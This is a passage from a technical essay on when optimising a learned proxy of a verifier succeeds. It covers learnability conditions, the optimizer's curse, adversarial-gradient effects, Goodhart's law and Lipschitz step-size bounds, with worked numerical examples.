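These are all worst-case results. They show that learnability and easy optimisation do not together guarantee success from labels, but not that a typical test suite behaves like a hidden partition. Some functions are easy to optimise from labels. If each element adds a fixed amount to the total, one can estimate that amount by comparing the average label of samples with and without the element, and then choose the k elements with the highest estimates. Balkanski and colleagues prove that this gets arbitrarily close to the optimum as n grows,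 provided the samples include each element independently and neither too rarely nor too often.

### Accuracy at every input

A proxy is safe to optimise if it is accurate at every input. If f is within ε of F at every input, the input that minimises f has a true value at most 2ε above the minimum of F. For a verifier, an error below 1/2 on every program would be enough, because any score above 1/2 would then mean that V accepts the program.

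But finding the minimum of f may still be infeasible, because small errors can destroy the structure that made F easy to optimise. In *Information-theoretic lower bounds for convex optimization with erroneous oracles*, Singer and Vondrák prove what they call "stark" impossibility results for minimising a convex function when an algorithm can query it at any point but the values it receives may be off by up to ε.

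Balkanski and colleagues therefore define a stricter condition, recoverability. A function is recoverable if polynomially many samples are enough to learn it to within a factor of 1 ± 1/n² at every input. With n = 100 elements, this allows an error of 0.01%. If a coverage function is recoverable, running the greedy algorithm on the learned function gives almost the same 63% guarantee as running it with an oracle.

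Few functions are known to meet this condition. One example is a function that depends on only a fixed number of elements, because enough samples will include every combination of them. Qian and colleagues consider recoverability too strong to hold in practice. It would be an extreme requirement for a verifier. A multiplicative error on a value of 0 is still 0, so the proxy would have to score every rejected input at exactly 0, which would make it a nearly perfect copy of V.

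Optimisation can also succeed when the function is not recoverable. Suppose the value of a set is the value of its best single element. The weaker elements never affect the label of a set that contains a stronger one, so their values can remain unknown. But if a sample contains the best element, it is already an optimal set, so returning the sample with the highest label is enough.

### Accuracy along the optimiser's path

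Qian and colleagues propose that a proxy needs to be accurate only on the inputs the optimiser visits. They call this algorithm-dependent learnability and define two forms of it.

The value-query form is for algorithms that compare function values. Let A be the algorithm. With high probability over the training samples, every input x that A evaluates while running on f must satisfy

(1 − ρ)F(x) ≤ f(x) ≤ (1 + ρ)F(x),

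where ρ is a fixed relative error below 1. The first-order form is for algorithms that follow gradients. It requires the gradient gap, ‖∇f(x) − ∇F(x)‖, to be at most ζ at every point where A asks for a gradient, and allows any gap elsewhere.

For discrete inputs, Qian and colleagues prove that the value-query form is sufficient for the greedy algorithm on functions such as coverage. To choose 10 elements out of 100, the greedy algorithm evaluates 955 sets instead of all of the roughly 17 trillion sets of size ten. But errors build up with each step. If the algorithm chooses 10 elements, their formula guarantees 65% of the optimum at ρ = 0, 59% at ρ = 0.01 and 30% at ρ = 0.1. If it chooses 100, an error of 1% reduces the guarantee from 63% to 31%.

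They prove a similar result for local search, which adds or removes one element at a time, on submodular functions that can fall as well as rise when a set grows. The guarantee for local search is even more sensitive to error. With n = 100, an error of 1% reduces it from about 33% to about 14%.

The guarantee for the first-order form concerns projected gradient descent on a convex function. After each gradient step, this algorithm moves to the nearest point inside the permitted region, and at the end it returns the average of the points visited. Suppose the region has diameter R and the true gradient's norm is at most K. With a step size of R/((K + ζ)√T), the average of T points has a true value above the minimum by at most

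(K + ζ)R/√T + ζR.

The proof uses the fact that a convex function lies above its tangents, so F(x) − F(x*) ≤ ∇F(x)·(x − x*) at each point x, where x* minimises F. Replacing the true gradient with the proxy's changes the right-hand side by at most ζR, and the rest of the usual proof still works. If R = K = 1 and ζ = 0.1, the bound is 0.21 after 100 steps and 0.111 after 10,000, and more steps cannot bring it below 0.1.

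This theorem requires F to be convex and differentiable, so it does not apply to a verifier on rounded points. The value-query definition can still be applied to a verifier, and it would rule out adversarial optima, because the algorithm returns an input it has evaluated. If V is 0 at that input, the proxy must be 0 there too.

The search can still fail to find anything good. In the hidden-set example, a search that starts from the empty set and adds elements while the score falls will stop immediately. The proxy is exactly right about every set the search evaluates, but the result is 0.5 when the minimum is 0. The search would have stopped in the same place with true values, so accuracy along the path helps only if the algorithm would have succeeded with the true function. An algorithm that evaluates the 10,000 sets with one missing element would find G from true values, but the proxy is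 wrong about 9,900 of those sets.

The path also depends on the proxy, so no one knows where f needs to be accurate until it has been trained and the search has run. Labelling the inputs on that path and retraining produces a different proxy, and the search may then follow a different path. Even checking the condition requires true values or gradients along the path, which offline optimisation does not provide.

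Qian and colleagues work around this by constructing plausible search paths from the existing data and training a model on them. Their method did well on a set of design benchmarks, but they describe the link between these paths and their theorems as "motivational rather than a formal implication".

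## Which way the proxy's gradient points

A proxy with few errors would be fairly safe to optimise if the search met those errors only by chance. But a search moves towards high scores, and overestimates are high scores. To measure this effect, write the proxy as the true function plus an error:

f(x) = F(x) + e(x).

The error e is positive where the proxy overestimates and negative where it underestimates.

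### Choosing the highest estimate

The simplest search scores a list of candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that the winner's score is too high on average, even if every candidate's score is unbiased, meaning that its error averages zero. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Let a be the candidate with the highest score and b the one with the highest true value. Then

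f(a) − F(a) ≥ f(a) − F(b) ≥ f(b) − F(b).

The first inequality holds because F(b) is at least F(a), and the second because f(a) is at least f(b). The errors don't affect which candidate is a, so the right-hand side averages zero. The winner's overestimate on the left therefore averages at least zero.

Suppose all the candidates have the same true value and their errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The highest score is then too high by an average of 0.85 with three candidates and 1.54 with ten, according to the figures from Smith and Winkler that Ben-Haim reproduces. With a thousand candidates, the average error in the highest score is 3.24.

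The effect is weaker when the candidates' true values differ, because the best candidate is more likely to score highest. With three candidates whose true values are one standard deviation apart, the best one scores highest 73% of the time, and the top score is too high by 0.54 on average. The original paper gave 0.22, which *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) attributes to a mistake in the simulation.

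In these examples, no other rule would choose better than picking the highest score, even though that score is inflated. But if a verifier rejects almost everything, rejected inputs have many more chances to get a high score. Suppose one accepted program scores 1 plus noise and a million rejected programs score 0 plus noise, where the noise has a standard deviation of 0.25. The highest score among the rejected programs is about 1.2 on average, and the accepted program scores highest only about one time in five. That is much better than choosing at random, but the search still usually returns a program that V rejects.

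These figures assume independent errors. If every score were too high by the same amount, the ranking would not change and the errors would do no harm. Smith and Winkler therefore expect positively correlated errors to shrink the effect. A smooth proxy has similar errors at neighbouring inputs, so comparing a few close neighbours is less risky than comparing unrelated candidates. But because the error changes gradually, it can also rise steadily over some distance, and gradient ascent can follow that rise.

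### How small slopes add up

Suppose for now that F has a gradient, as it might if the oracle returned a graded score. Then ∇f = ∇F + ∇e, and a small step η∇f changes the error by about

η ∇e·∇f = η(‖∇e‖² + ∇e·∇F).

A step in a random direction is equally likely to raise or lower the error. But if the gradients of F and e are unrelated, ∇e·∇F averages zero, so a step along the proxy's gradient raises the error by η‖∇e‖² on average. The error falls only when ∇e·∇F is below −‖∇e‖².

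By the same calculation, the step raises F by η‖∇F‖² on average. The real share of the gain therefore depends on the squared lengths of ∇F and ∇e. The squared length of ∇e is a sum over coordinates, so it can be large in high dimension even if the error slopes only slightly along each one.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a similar argument to explain why tiny changes to an image can make a classifier mislabel it. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of n inputs whose weights have average magnitude m. Changing every input by ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight, raises the score by εmn. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs. If every weight has magnitude 0.01 and every input changes by 0.007, the score rises by 10.5. With randomly chosen signs, changes of the same size would typically move the score by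 only about 0.03.

In "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples", Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy altered images in a single step, changing each pixel by ε in the direction given by the sign of the loss gradient for that pixel. They tested trained networks on MNIST digits, whose pixel values run from 0 to 1. With ε = 0.25, a simple linear classifier got 99.9% of the altered images wrong, and a deeper network got 89.4% wrong with an average confidence of 97.6%.

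Researchers disagree about whether this linear account explains adversarial examples in deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* tested the account's assumption that a network is nearly linear between an image and its altered version.

In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019), the images altered by the attack lay many linear regions away from the originals, and the network was less linear in the direction of the attack than in random directions. *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) describes a rival account, in which networks rely on features that predict the label but that small changes can disrupt. The argument about ∇e·∇f does not depend on which account is right, because it uses only the slope at the current point, which gradient ascent recalculates at every step.

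### Attacking a classifier and optimising a proxy

Attacking a classifier and optimising a proxy involve the same computation, which differentiates the network's output with respect to its input while holding the weights fixed. Suppose f(z) is the predicted probability of acceptance and an attacker wants the classifier to output "accept". The usual attack reduces the loss −log f(z), whose gradient is −∇f(z)/f(z), so it moves z in the direction of ∇f(z). Gradient ascent on f moves z in the same direction.

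Unlike the engineer, who succeeds only if the classifier is right, an attacker succeeds when it is wrong. The attacker also normally stays close to the original input, so that a person would still give the altered input its original label, whereas the engineer may allow the search to go much further.

Bouchet and Vidal (2025) exploit this equivalence in *Optimization by Directional Attacks*, using existing attack algorithms to improve the inputs of trained networks, including networks that stand in for simulators. In their example, ResNet18, a standard image classifier, identified a photograph of a Samoyed dog with 88% confidence. After an attack that changed each pixel value by at most 0.01, the network classified the picture as a crane with almost 100% confidence. The altered picture would be a near-perfect solution if the objective were to maximise the network's "crane" score.

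Bouchet and Vidal found that attack steps were unreliable on their own, so they alternated them with a slower search that doesn't use gradients. The combination outperformed standard methods on three problems. But they defined the objective by the network's output, so these results do not show that a simulator's output would match the network's.

One defence against attacks is to include them in the training data. When Goodfellow and colleagues did this, a network's error rate on altered digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, although its average confidence in the remaining mistakes was still 81.4%. They gave each altered image the label of the original, which is reasonable for a slightly altered picture of a digit but not for a slightly altered program. An engineer would have to label each new program by running V, which offline optimisation does not allow.

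### A path that misses every accepted input

Consider a proxy with one relevant coordinate, u, and 1,000 others, w₁ to w₁₀₀₀, that hardly vary in the data:

f = u + 0.05(w₁ + … + w₁₀₀₀).

The verifier accepts an input if u is at least 1 and ‖w‖, the norm of the other coordinates, is at most 1.

Training can easily fail to remove small slopes like these. In a linear model with squared loss, the gradient for the weight on wᵢ is proportional to the average product of wᵢ and the prediction error. If wᵢ is close to zero in every example, training hardly moves that weight from its random starting value.

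An ordinary accuracy test would not reveal the problem. Suppose the coordinates in the data are independent and normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of 1 for u and 0.01 for each wᵢ. The norm of w is then about 0.32, well inside the limit, so the verdict depends only on u. Together, the 1,000 small slopes add noise to the score with a standard deviation of only 0.016. Predicting "accept" whenever f is at least 1 is correct for about 99.7% of new inputs from the same distribution.

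The gradient of f is (1, 0.05, …, 0.05) everywhere. Its squared length is 1 + 1,000 × 0.05² = 3.5. The 1,000 irrelevant coordinates contribute 2.5 of this, so they account for about 71% of the score gained at every step.

Starting from the origin, the search moves along the line u = t, wᵢ = 0.05t, on which

‖w‖ = 0.05√1000 t ≈ 1.58t.

The first condition for acceptance requires t ≥ 1 and the second requires t ≤ 0.63, so no point on the line satisfies both. Because the gradient is constant, the step size affects only which points on the line the search visits. At u = 1 the proxy's score is 3.5 and still rising, but V is 0. Increasing u alone would have reached an accepted input with a score of 1.

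The outcome depends on the number of irrelevant coordinates. If there were 100 of them, ‖w‖ would be 0.5t and V would accept every point from t = 1 to t = 2, so a search would succeed only if it stopped in that range. With more than 400, the path never enters the accepted set.

Directions along which the data never varies can also be harmless. In the 24-number embedding of the token programs, the six numbers for each position always add up to 1, so the labels do not constrain the proxy's slope in the direction that raises all six equally. But moving in that direction does not change which number is largest, so the program and its verdict stay the same.

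### When the training gradient does not depend on the target

The gradients so far have been with respect to the input, but training follows the gradient with respect to the weights. For some verifiers, this gradient contains almost no information about which inputs V accepts.

*Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) shows this for parity functions. V accepts a string of d bits if a hidden subset of its positions contains an odd number of ones. There are 2^d possible subsets, so there are 2^d possible verifiers.

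Write the verdict h(x) as +1 or −1, and let p(x) be the network's output. For squared loss, the gradient with respect to the weights is

E[p(x) ∂p(x)] − E[h(x) ∂p(x)],

where ∂p(x) is the derivative of the output with respect to the weights and the averages are over random strings. Only the second term depends on the hidden subset, and it measures how strongly ∂p correlates with h. Any two different parity functions are uncorrelated over random strings, so a fixed ∂p cannot correlate strongly with many of them. Its squared correlations with all 2^d functions add up to at most G², where G² is a bound on the average squared length of ∂p. If the subset is chosen at random, the variance of the gradient is therefore at most

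G²/2^d.

For d = 30, the bound is less than a billionth of G². It applies at any fixed setting of the weights and to any architecture. In the paper's experiment, a network with one hidden layer, large enough to represent every parity function, stayed at chance accuracy throughout training at around d = 30.

This result concerns the updates to the proxy's weights, but it also affects where the search ends when it follows ∇f(z). If every hidden subset produces nearly the same weight updates, then training from the same starting weights produces nearly the same proxy, and the search ends at nearly the same string. For any string other than all zeros, exactly half of the possible subsets make V accept it. Following this proxy's gradient therefore finds an accepted string only about half the time, which is about as well as guessing at random.

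The labels identify the target. Each verdict is a linear equation modulo 2, so slightly more than d random strings are usually enough to solve for the hidden subset by elimination. This differs from Balkanski and Singer's hidden sets, where the labels give any algorithm almost no information.

The theorem also does not prove that every form of gradient training must fail. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' formal impossibility result assumes that each gradient has a tiny error, much smaller than a computer's rounding error. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) points out that a suitable algorithm can reconstruct the parity function from exact gradients on a list of random inputs. An earlier version, *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018), conjectures that gradient descent could learn a random parity function from carefully constructed starting weights. The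 difficulty also depends on not knowing the subset in advance. If the subset is known to contain every position, a suitable recurrent network can learn the function.

### If the error were unrelated noise

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people optimise for it. In online discussions of how it applies to gradient descent, some people argue that errors in a proxy need not cause this problem. If the error is unrelated to the truth and equally large everywhere, a higher score is still evidence of a higher true value, so maximising the proxy remains the best policy. The proxy's gradient is useful too. Along any coordinate, if the slopes of F and e are uncorrelated across inputs,

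cov(∂f, ∂F) = cov(∂F + ∂e, ∂F) = var(∂F),

which is positive unless F has the same slope everywhere. Even if the error's slopes are typically twice as large as those of F, the correlation between ∂f and ∂F is 0.45.

The argument is mostly right under its assumptions, and it may help explain successes such as Renda and colleagues' CPU simulator. But *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* shows that even independent errors can be a problem if they are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than in a normal distribution. Suppose the true values and the errors are both normal with mean zero and equal spread. Inputs that score 10 then have an average true value of 5. If the errors are heavy-tailed instead, a score of 10 most likely comes from an ordinary true value and an error of nearly 10, so strong optimisation raises the true value very little.

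The assumption that errors are equally large everywhere is also unrealistic for a learned proxy, because labels constrain it less and less as the distance from the data grows. Suppose true values are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and an input's error has standard deviation σ. The best estimate of the true value is then

f(x)/(1 + σ²).

An input near the data with a score of 1.0 and σ = 0.2 has an estimated value of 0.96. A distant input with a score of 1.5 and σ = 2 has an estimated value of 0.30. Gradient ascent on f still favours the distant input because its score is higher.

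This adjustment is a simple case of the Bayesian remedy that Smith and Winkler recommend, which removes the bias by combining each estimate with prior knowledge. Ben-Haim asks where the necessary probability distributions would come from. For a proxy, the hardest to obtain is the distribution of the error's size far from the data, where there are no labels to measure it.

Policy gradient, which trains a model to generate outputs that receive high rewards, automatically limits the influence of distant errors. It multiplies each output's contribution to the update by the model's current probability of producing that output. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove that, in a simplified setting, reward errors have little effect if they are confined to outputs the model is very unlikely to produce at the start. Longer training requires a smaller starting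 probability for the guarantee to hold. They also show that underrating mediocre outputs can speed up learning by preventing the model from settling on them. Gradient ascent on an input does not weight its updates by probability, so the proxy's slope has its full effect however improbable the current input is.

If the proxy's scores stay between 0 and 1, its error depends on the verifier's verdict, because the proxy can only overestimate rejected inputs and underestimate accepted ones. If scores can exceed 1, any amount above 1 is error, because the verifier V never outputs more than 1.

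A positive correlation between gradients may not be enough either. In the 1,000-coordinate example, increasing u alone reaches the accepted set, and the proxy's gradient has a cosine similarity of 0.53 with that direction. The search still fails because the other coordinates leave their permitted range before u reaches 1.

The gradient of a discrete verifier V is zero almost everywhere, so the argument from correlated gradients does not apply directly. Since the proxy is f = V + e, its gradient is almost everywhere the gradient of its error, ∇f = ∇e. Following that gradient may still lead to accepted inputs, but only because of V's values some distance away.

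One way to include that behaviour is to average V over random displacements of the input. Let V_σ(z) be the probability that V accepts z after adding independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to each coordinate. This smoothed verifier does have a gradient. If V accepts everything on one side of a flat boundary, the slope of V_σ at a distance r from the boundary is

exp(−r²/(2σ²)) / (σ√(2π)).

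This is 0.40/σ at the boundary and about 0.0000015/σ at a distance of 5σ.

Near the boundary, an engineer can estimate the gradient's direction by running V on random nearby points and subtracting the average rejected point from the average accepted one. In d dimensions, about 1.6d labels give a direction roughly 45 degrees from the true one, so an input with 1,001 coordinates needs about 1,600 labels for that accuracy. A proxy fitted to such labels could have a useful gradient there. At 5σ from the boundary, V accepts only about one nearby point in 3.5 million, so 1,600 labels would almost certainly all be rejections.

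Even dense sampling may not help if the verdict changes too often. Suppose V checks the parity of 15 hidden positions, and we smooth it by flipping each bit of a string with probability 1/4. The probability of acceptance is within 0.002 percentage points of 50% for every string, so the smoothed verifier is almost flat.

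## What Lipschitz bounds guarantee about step size and direction

Making the proxy smooth and taking small steps is a natural precaution when its gradient can mislead a search. Lipschitz bounds give this approach exact guarantees, but the easily obtained ones cover only the proxy's own score. A guarantee about the true score also depends on how fast the oracle changes, which an engineer rarely knows.

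### Constants of the proxy and of the oracle

The proxy f has a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how steep it is, and a smoothness constant β, which limits how fast its slope changes. The true function F may have its own Lipschitz constant ℓ and smoothness constant μ.

Making the proxy smoother does not change ℓ or μ. Suppose F(u) = sin(20u)/20, so that ℓ = 1 and μ = 20, and suppose F is zero at every labelled point. The proxy f(u) = 0 fits all the labels and has L = β = 0, the smallest possible values. Its gradient is zero everywhere, but the slope of F is 1 or −1 at every labelled point.

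### A step that raises the proxy's score

The smoothness constant β determines how large a gradient step can be before it might overshoot. Move from z to z + v. A fraction t of the way along, the gradient differs from ∇f(z) by at most βt‖v‖, so the rate at which f rises is at least ∇f(z)·v − βt‖v‖². Integrating from t = 0 to t = 1 gives

f(z + v) ≥ f(z) + ∇f(z)·v − (β/2)‖v‖².

For a gradient step, v = η∇f(z), and the bound becomes

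f(z + η∇f(z)) ≥ f(z) + η(1 − βη/2)‖∇f(z)‖².

If ∇f is β-Lipschitz and the step size η is at most 1/β, the ascent lemma guarantees that a gradient step from z raises the score f by at least (η/2)‖∇f(z)‖². For example, f(z) = −z² has β = 2. From any nonzero z, a step size of 0.5 reaches the peak in one step, a step size of 1 moves z to −z and leaves the score unchanged, and any larger step size lowers the score.

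The Lipschitz constant L can't replace β here. The function f(u) = −|u| has L = 1, but its slope jumps at the peak. From u = 0.01, a step of size 0.1 lands at −0.09, and the score falls from −0.01 to −0.09. ReLU networks have such kinks, so the lemma does not cover a step that crosses one.

If f can rise by at most 1 in total, it can't keep rising by a large amount at every step. Within m steps, the search must reach a point where ‖∇f‖² is at most 2/(mη). With η = 0.1 and m = 1,000, the gradient's norm at that point is at most about 0.14, so the proxy is nearly flat there.

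None of these guarantees involves the oracle. In the earlier example with 1,000 irrelevant coordinates, the proxy was linear, so β = 0 and the lemma allows a step of any size. Every step raises the proxy's score, but none reaches an accepted input. *Inference-time optimization for experiment-grounded protein ensemble generation* (2026) proves a related convergence result for a search over protein structures. It states explicitly that the guarantee applies to the surrogate objective and does not ensure steady progress on the true one.

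### How far the search can travel

The Lipschitz constant L does limit distance. One step has length η‖∇f(z)‖, which is at most ηL, so m steps end no further than

mηL

from the start. Suppose L = 2, η = 0.01 and the proxy is reliable within 0.25 of a labelled starting point. Each step covers at most 0.02, so twelve steps cover at most 0.24 and are safe. A thirteenth could leave the reliable region.

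The same constant limits how much the search can raise the score. Within the reliable radius of 0.25, a proxy with L = 2 can rise by at most 0.5, so raising the score from 0 to 1 requires travelling at least 0.5, twice that radius. Halving L allows 25 safe steps instead of 12, but it also doubles the minimum distance the search must travel, from 0.5 to 1.

This distance bound assumes plain gradient ascent. Many implementations instead use Adam, which rescales the step in each coordinate to roughly the learning rate, however small the gradient is. *Learning Surrogates for Offline Black-Box Optimization via Gradient Matching* (Hoang, Fadhel and colleagues, 2024) runs Adam for 150 steps with a learning rate of 0.01 on discrete tasks, so each coordinate can move by about 1.5 even if L is tiny.

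The reliable radius itself does not follow from L. Bian and Xie define it by comparing the proxy with the true function. Take the largest gradient gap within a distance δ of a point. It must be at most

ε₀ + κδ,

where ε₀ is a tolerated minimum error, or floor, and κ is the rate at which the tolerance grows with distance. The largest error in value must meet a similar limit that grows with δ². The reliable radius is the largest distance up to which both conditions hold at every δ.

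Classical theory for polynomial models sets the floor to zero. Any network with some gradient error at the starting point then has a reliable radius of zero, because the tolerance shrinks to zero with δ but the error does not. With a positive floor the radius can be positive, but someone has to decide how much error is acceptable, and measuring the error requires access to F.

### How far the search falls behind the true gradient

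Hoang and colleagues bound the cost of following the wrong gradient. They compare two searches that start at the same point and take m steps of size η, one along ∇f and the other along ∇F. The performance gap is the difference between the true values at the two end points. Their Theorem 3.2 states that, from any starting point,

performance gap ≤ mηℓ(1 + ημ)^(m−1) × (largest gradient gap),

where the largest gradient gap is the maximum of ‖∇f − ∇F‖ over all inputs.

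The formula comes from adding up the displacements that individual steps can cause. A step along ∇f instead of ∇F puts the search off course by at most η times the gradient gap. Each later step can multiply that displacement by up to 1 + ημ, because the true gradients at two points a distance r apart can differ by up to μr. Each of the m steps adds one such displacement, which is multiplied at most m − 1 times. Multiplying the total displacement by ℓ gives the largest possible difference in true value.

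For ℓ = 1, μ = 2 and m = 100, the bound depends on the step size as follows. The second column is mηℓ², the most that the search along the true gradient could gain.

| Step size η | Largest possible true gain | Multiplier of the gradient gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.12 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 7.1 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 6.9 × 10⁸ |

If true scores lie between 0 and 1, the performance gap cannot exceed 1. A multiplier of about 7 therefore gives an informative bound only if the gradient gap is below 0.14, and one of about 7 × 10⁸ is useless in practice.

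Hoang and colleagues point out that choosing η ≤ 1/m removes the exponential dependence on the number of steps, because the multiplier then stays below ℓe^μ. The multiplier still grows exponentially with μ, and at η = 0.01 it is about 7 × 10⁷ when μ is 20 instead of 2. They write that all their experiments satisfy η ≤ 1/m, although the learning rate of 0.01 on the discrete tasks is slightly more than 1/150.

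The exponential growth is a worst case. It can occur near the dividing line between two peaks of F, where a small displacement sends the search up the wrong one. If F is concave, with a single peak, gradient steps with η ≤ 2/μ never move two searches further apart. The multiplier is then only mηℓ, which is 10 in the last row of the table instead of 6.9 × 10⁸.

The performance gap approaches zero as η or m does, but only because both searches barely move. Hoang and colleagues describe this as a balance between the risk and the potential of the search. In the table, reducing the step size from 0.01 to 0.001 cuts the multiplier from 7.1 to 0.12, but also cuts the largest possible gain from 1 to 0.1. The ratio of the multiplier to the gain is (1 + ημ)^(m−1)/ℓ, which never falls below 1/ℓ. If the gradient gap is as large as ℓ, the steepest slope of F, the bound therefore allows a loss at least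 as large as any possible gain, whatever the step size.

Smaller steps do not reduce the gradient gap, because the gap at a point depends on f and F there and not on the step size η. Halving η and doubling the number of steps leads the search along nearly the same path. As η approaches zero, that path approaches a smooth curve determined by ∇f.

Making the proxy flatter can widen the gradient gap. Where the slope of F is ℓ, the gap is at least ℓ − L, so a proxy much flatter than the oracle must have a large gap somewhere. A second theorem by Hoang and colleagues gives a tighter bound for a proxy flatter than the oracle, but only if the proxy's error in value is also small enough at every input.

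Hoang and colleagues try to reduce the gradient gap through training. Their loss compares the difference in labels between two training inputs with the integral of the proxy's gradient along the line between them. They prove that the gap vanishes if this loss is zero for every pair of inputs in the space. But the integral equals the difference between the proxy's values at the two ends, so any proxy that fits a finite data set exactly has zero loss on it, including the sum of bumps that returns 0 for every unlabelled program. In practice they approximate the integral using gradients at a few points on each line, which somewhat constrains the slope there.

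### When the proxy's gradient improves the true objective

Bian and Xie give a simple test of direction. Since ∇f equals ∇F plus an error whose norm is the gradient gap,

∇F·∇f ≥ ‖∇F‖(‖∇F‖ − gradient gap).

If the gap is smaller than the norm of the true gradient, the right-hand side is positive, so a small enough step along ∇f improves F.

The ascent lemma, applied to F, shows how small the step must be. If η is at most 1/μ,

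F(z + η∇f) − F(z) ≥ η∇F·∇f − (η/2)‖∇f‖² = (η/2)(‖∇F‖² − gap²).

The step size limit is 1/μ, which depends on the oracle, whereas the limit for raising the proxy's score was 1/β. If the gap is half the norm of the true gradient, the step is guaranteed 75% of the gain the lemma guarantees for the true gradient. If the gap is nine-tenths of the norm, the step is guaranteed 19% of that gain.

A proxy can fail this test and still point in the right direction. If ∇f is three times as long as ∇F but has the same direction, the gap between them is twice the norm of ∇F. A proxy that passes at the start may also fail later, because ∇F shrinks to zero near a smooth peak of F but the gap may not.

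Applying the test at an unlabelled point z requires a bound on the gap between the true and proxy gradients there. One such bound is Bian and Xie's ε_g + (β + μ)h from earlier, where ε_g is the largest gradient error at the labelled points and h is the fill distance. The proof compares z with the nearest labelled point, which is at most h away. Between the two points, the true gradient changes by at most μh and the proxy's by at most βh, and at the labelled point the two gradients differ by at most ε_g.

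For example, if β = μ = 2, ε_g = 0.05 and the true gradient has norm 1, the bound guarantees an improving direction when h is below about 0.24. A volume argument like the earlier one shows that covering the unit cube this closely in 24 dimensions takes at least about 5 × 10¹⁷ labels.

Bian and Xie warn that these assumptions are strong. The smoothness constant of a trained network is rarely available in closed form, training errors are known only at the sampled points, and certifying a fill distance takes a lot of computation beyond a few dimensions. They therefore offer the results as "analytical tools" rather than certificates that anyone could check for a particular proxy.

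Accurate values do not by themselves imply accurate gradients. The error e(u) = 0.001 sin(1000u) never exceeds 0.001, but its slope reaches 1. Smoothness rules out such ripples. If the slope of the error is g at some point and can change at a rate of at most β + μ, the error must rise by at least g²/(2(β + μ)) in one direction and fall by as much in the other. An error that stays within ±ε everywhere therefore has

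gradient gap ≤ √(2ε(β + μ)).

With ε = 0.001 and β + μ = 4, the gap is at most 0.09. So if both functions are smooth and the proxy's values are accurate throughout the region, we can infer something about direction.

Kong and Fresca (2026), in *Audited Gradients, Anchored Policies*, found that learned models of fluid flow can make accurate predictions but have inaccurate gradients. They trained controllers by differentiating through a learned model and checked its gradients against those of a numerical solver. To estimate the solver's gradients, they ran it with each coordinate of the control action slightly increased and then slightly decreased, and divided the difference in outcome by the difference in action. One model's predictions had a correlation of 0.9996 with the solver's objective, but its gradients had a correlation of only 0.459 with the solver's.

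A successful check also applies only to the points tested. One of Kong and Fresca's models passed at a fixed action but failed around the actions the trained controller used. Another had a gradient correlation of 0.996, yet optimising a controller through it made the true objective 0.52% worse when they left out both their usual starting rule and the penalty for moving away from it.

### What changes when the oracle is a verifier

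These results assume that the true function has a gradient. Hoang and colleagues require that function to be differentiable or "sufficiently close" to a differentiable function, and argue that otherwise no differentiable proxy could approximate it well.

A verifier applied to rounded points does not meet this condition. Suppose a continuous function f has the value c at a boundary between accepted and rejected points. Close to the boundary, f is nearly c on both sides, but V is 1 on one side and 0 on the other. No number is less than 1/2 away from both 0 and 1, so the largest error of f is at least 1/2, regardless of the number of labels or the size of the network.

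We can avoid the problem by requiring F to match V only at actual programs and making F smooth in between. For the four-token programs, we can treat the six numbers at each position as probabilities and define F as the probability that V accepts a program whose tokens are drawn with those probabilities. If V accepts only the hidden target, F is the product of the four numbers that belong to the target's tokens.

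This F is differentiable, but its gradient is often too small to follow. At a program with two or more wrong tokens, at least two of the four numbers are zero, so ∇F is zero and no proxy can pass the direction test. At the centre, where all four numbers are 1/6, the norm of ∇F is about 0.009, so the proxy's gradient would have to be accurate to within 0.009. For programs of twelve tokens, the norm at the centre is about 10⁻⁸.

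The smoothed verifier V_σ, which averages V over normal noise with standard deviation σ, is also differentiable. At a flat boundary, its constants are ℓ = 0.40/σ and μ = 0.24/σ². Hoang and colleagues' limit ℓe^μ is about 0.5 with σ = 1, but about 10¹¹ with σ = 0.1. Heavy smoothing tightens the bound, but in the 24-number embedding the nearest boundary is only 0.71 from a program, so noise with σ = 1 averages the verdicts of many programs.

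The theorems also don't cover rounding the last point to a program. Any point less than 0.71 from a program rounds back to that program. The twelve safe steps in the earlier example cover at most 0.24, so they would return the program they started from. To produce a new program, the search has to move almost three times the reliable radius.

At points further from any program, rounding can undo the search's gains. The centre of the embedding is about 1.83 from every program, so with L = 2 the proxy's score could change by as much as 3.7 when the point is rounded. Where two tokens are nearly tied, a step of length 0.02 can make rounding choose "triple" instead of "double" and change the verdict from accept to reject.

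### Giving a network a Lipschitz bound

Many of the methods for bounding L come from work on protecting classifiers from adversarial attacks. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain the resulting guarantee in *Lipschitz Thinking*. By the same reasoning as the envelope, if L = 2 and an input scores 0.9, every input within a distance of 0.2 is also predicted "accept". The paper emphasises that this certifies that the prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If V rejects the input, a region of predicted acceptances surrounds the mistake, and halving L doubles the region's guaranteed radius.

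The usual way to bound L is to bound each layer. A layer that multiplies its input by a matrix W has a Lipschitz constant equal to the spectral norm of W, the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. Most common activation functions, including ReLU, have a constant of 1. Since stretching factors multiply when layers follow one another, L is at most the product of the spectral norms.

Spectral normalisation divides each weight matrix W by an estimate of its spectral norm, so that the product of the norms is about 1. The estimate typically comes from power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by W and its transpose until the vector lines up with the direction that W stretches most. Orthogonalisation keeps each matrix close to one that preserves the length of vectors. *LiST* (2026) describes these two methods as the traditional ways of fixing L at 1.

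A gradient penalty is less restrictive. It adds a term to the training loss that grows when ‖∇f(z)‖ exceeds a chosen limit at sampled points. This discourages steep slopes at those points but does not guarantee a bound on the slope elsewhere, including in regions a later search may enter.

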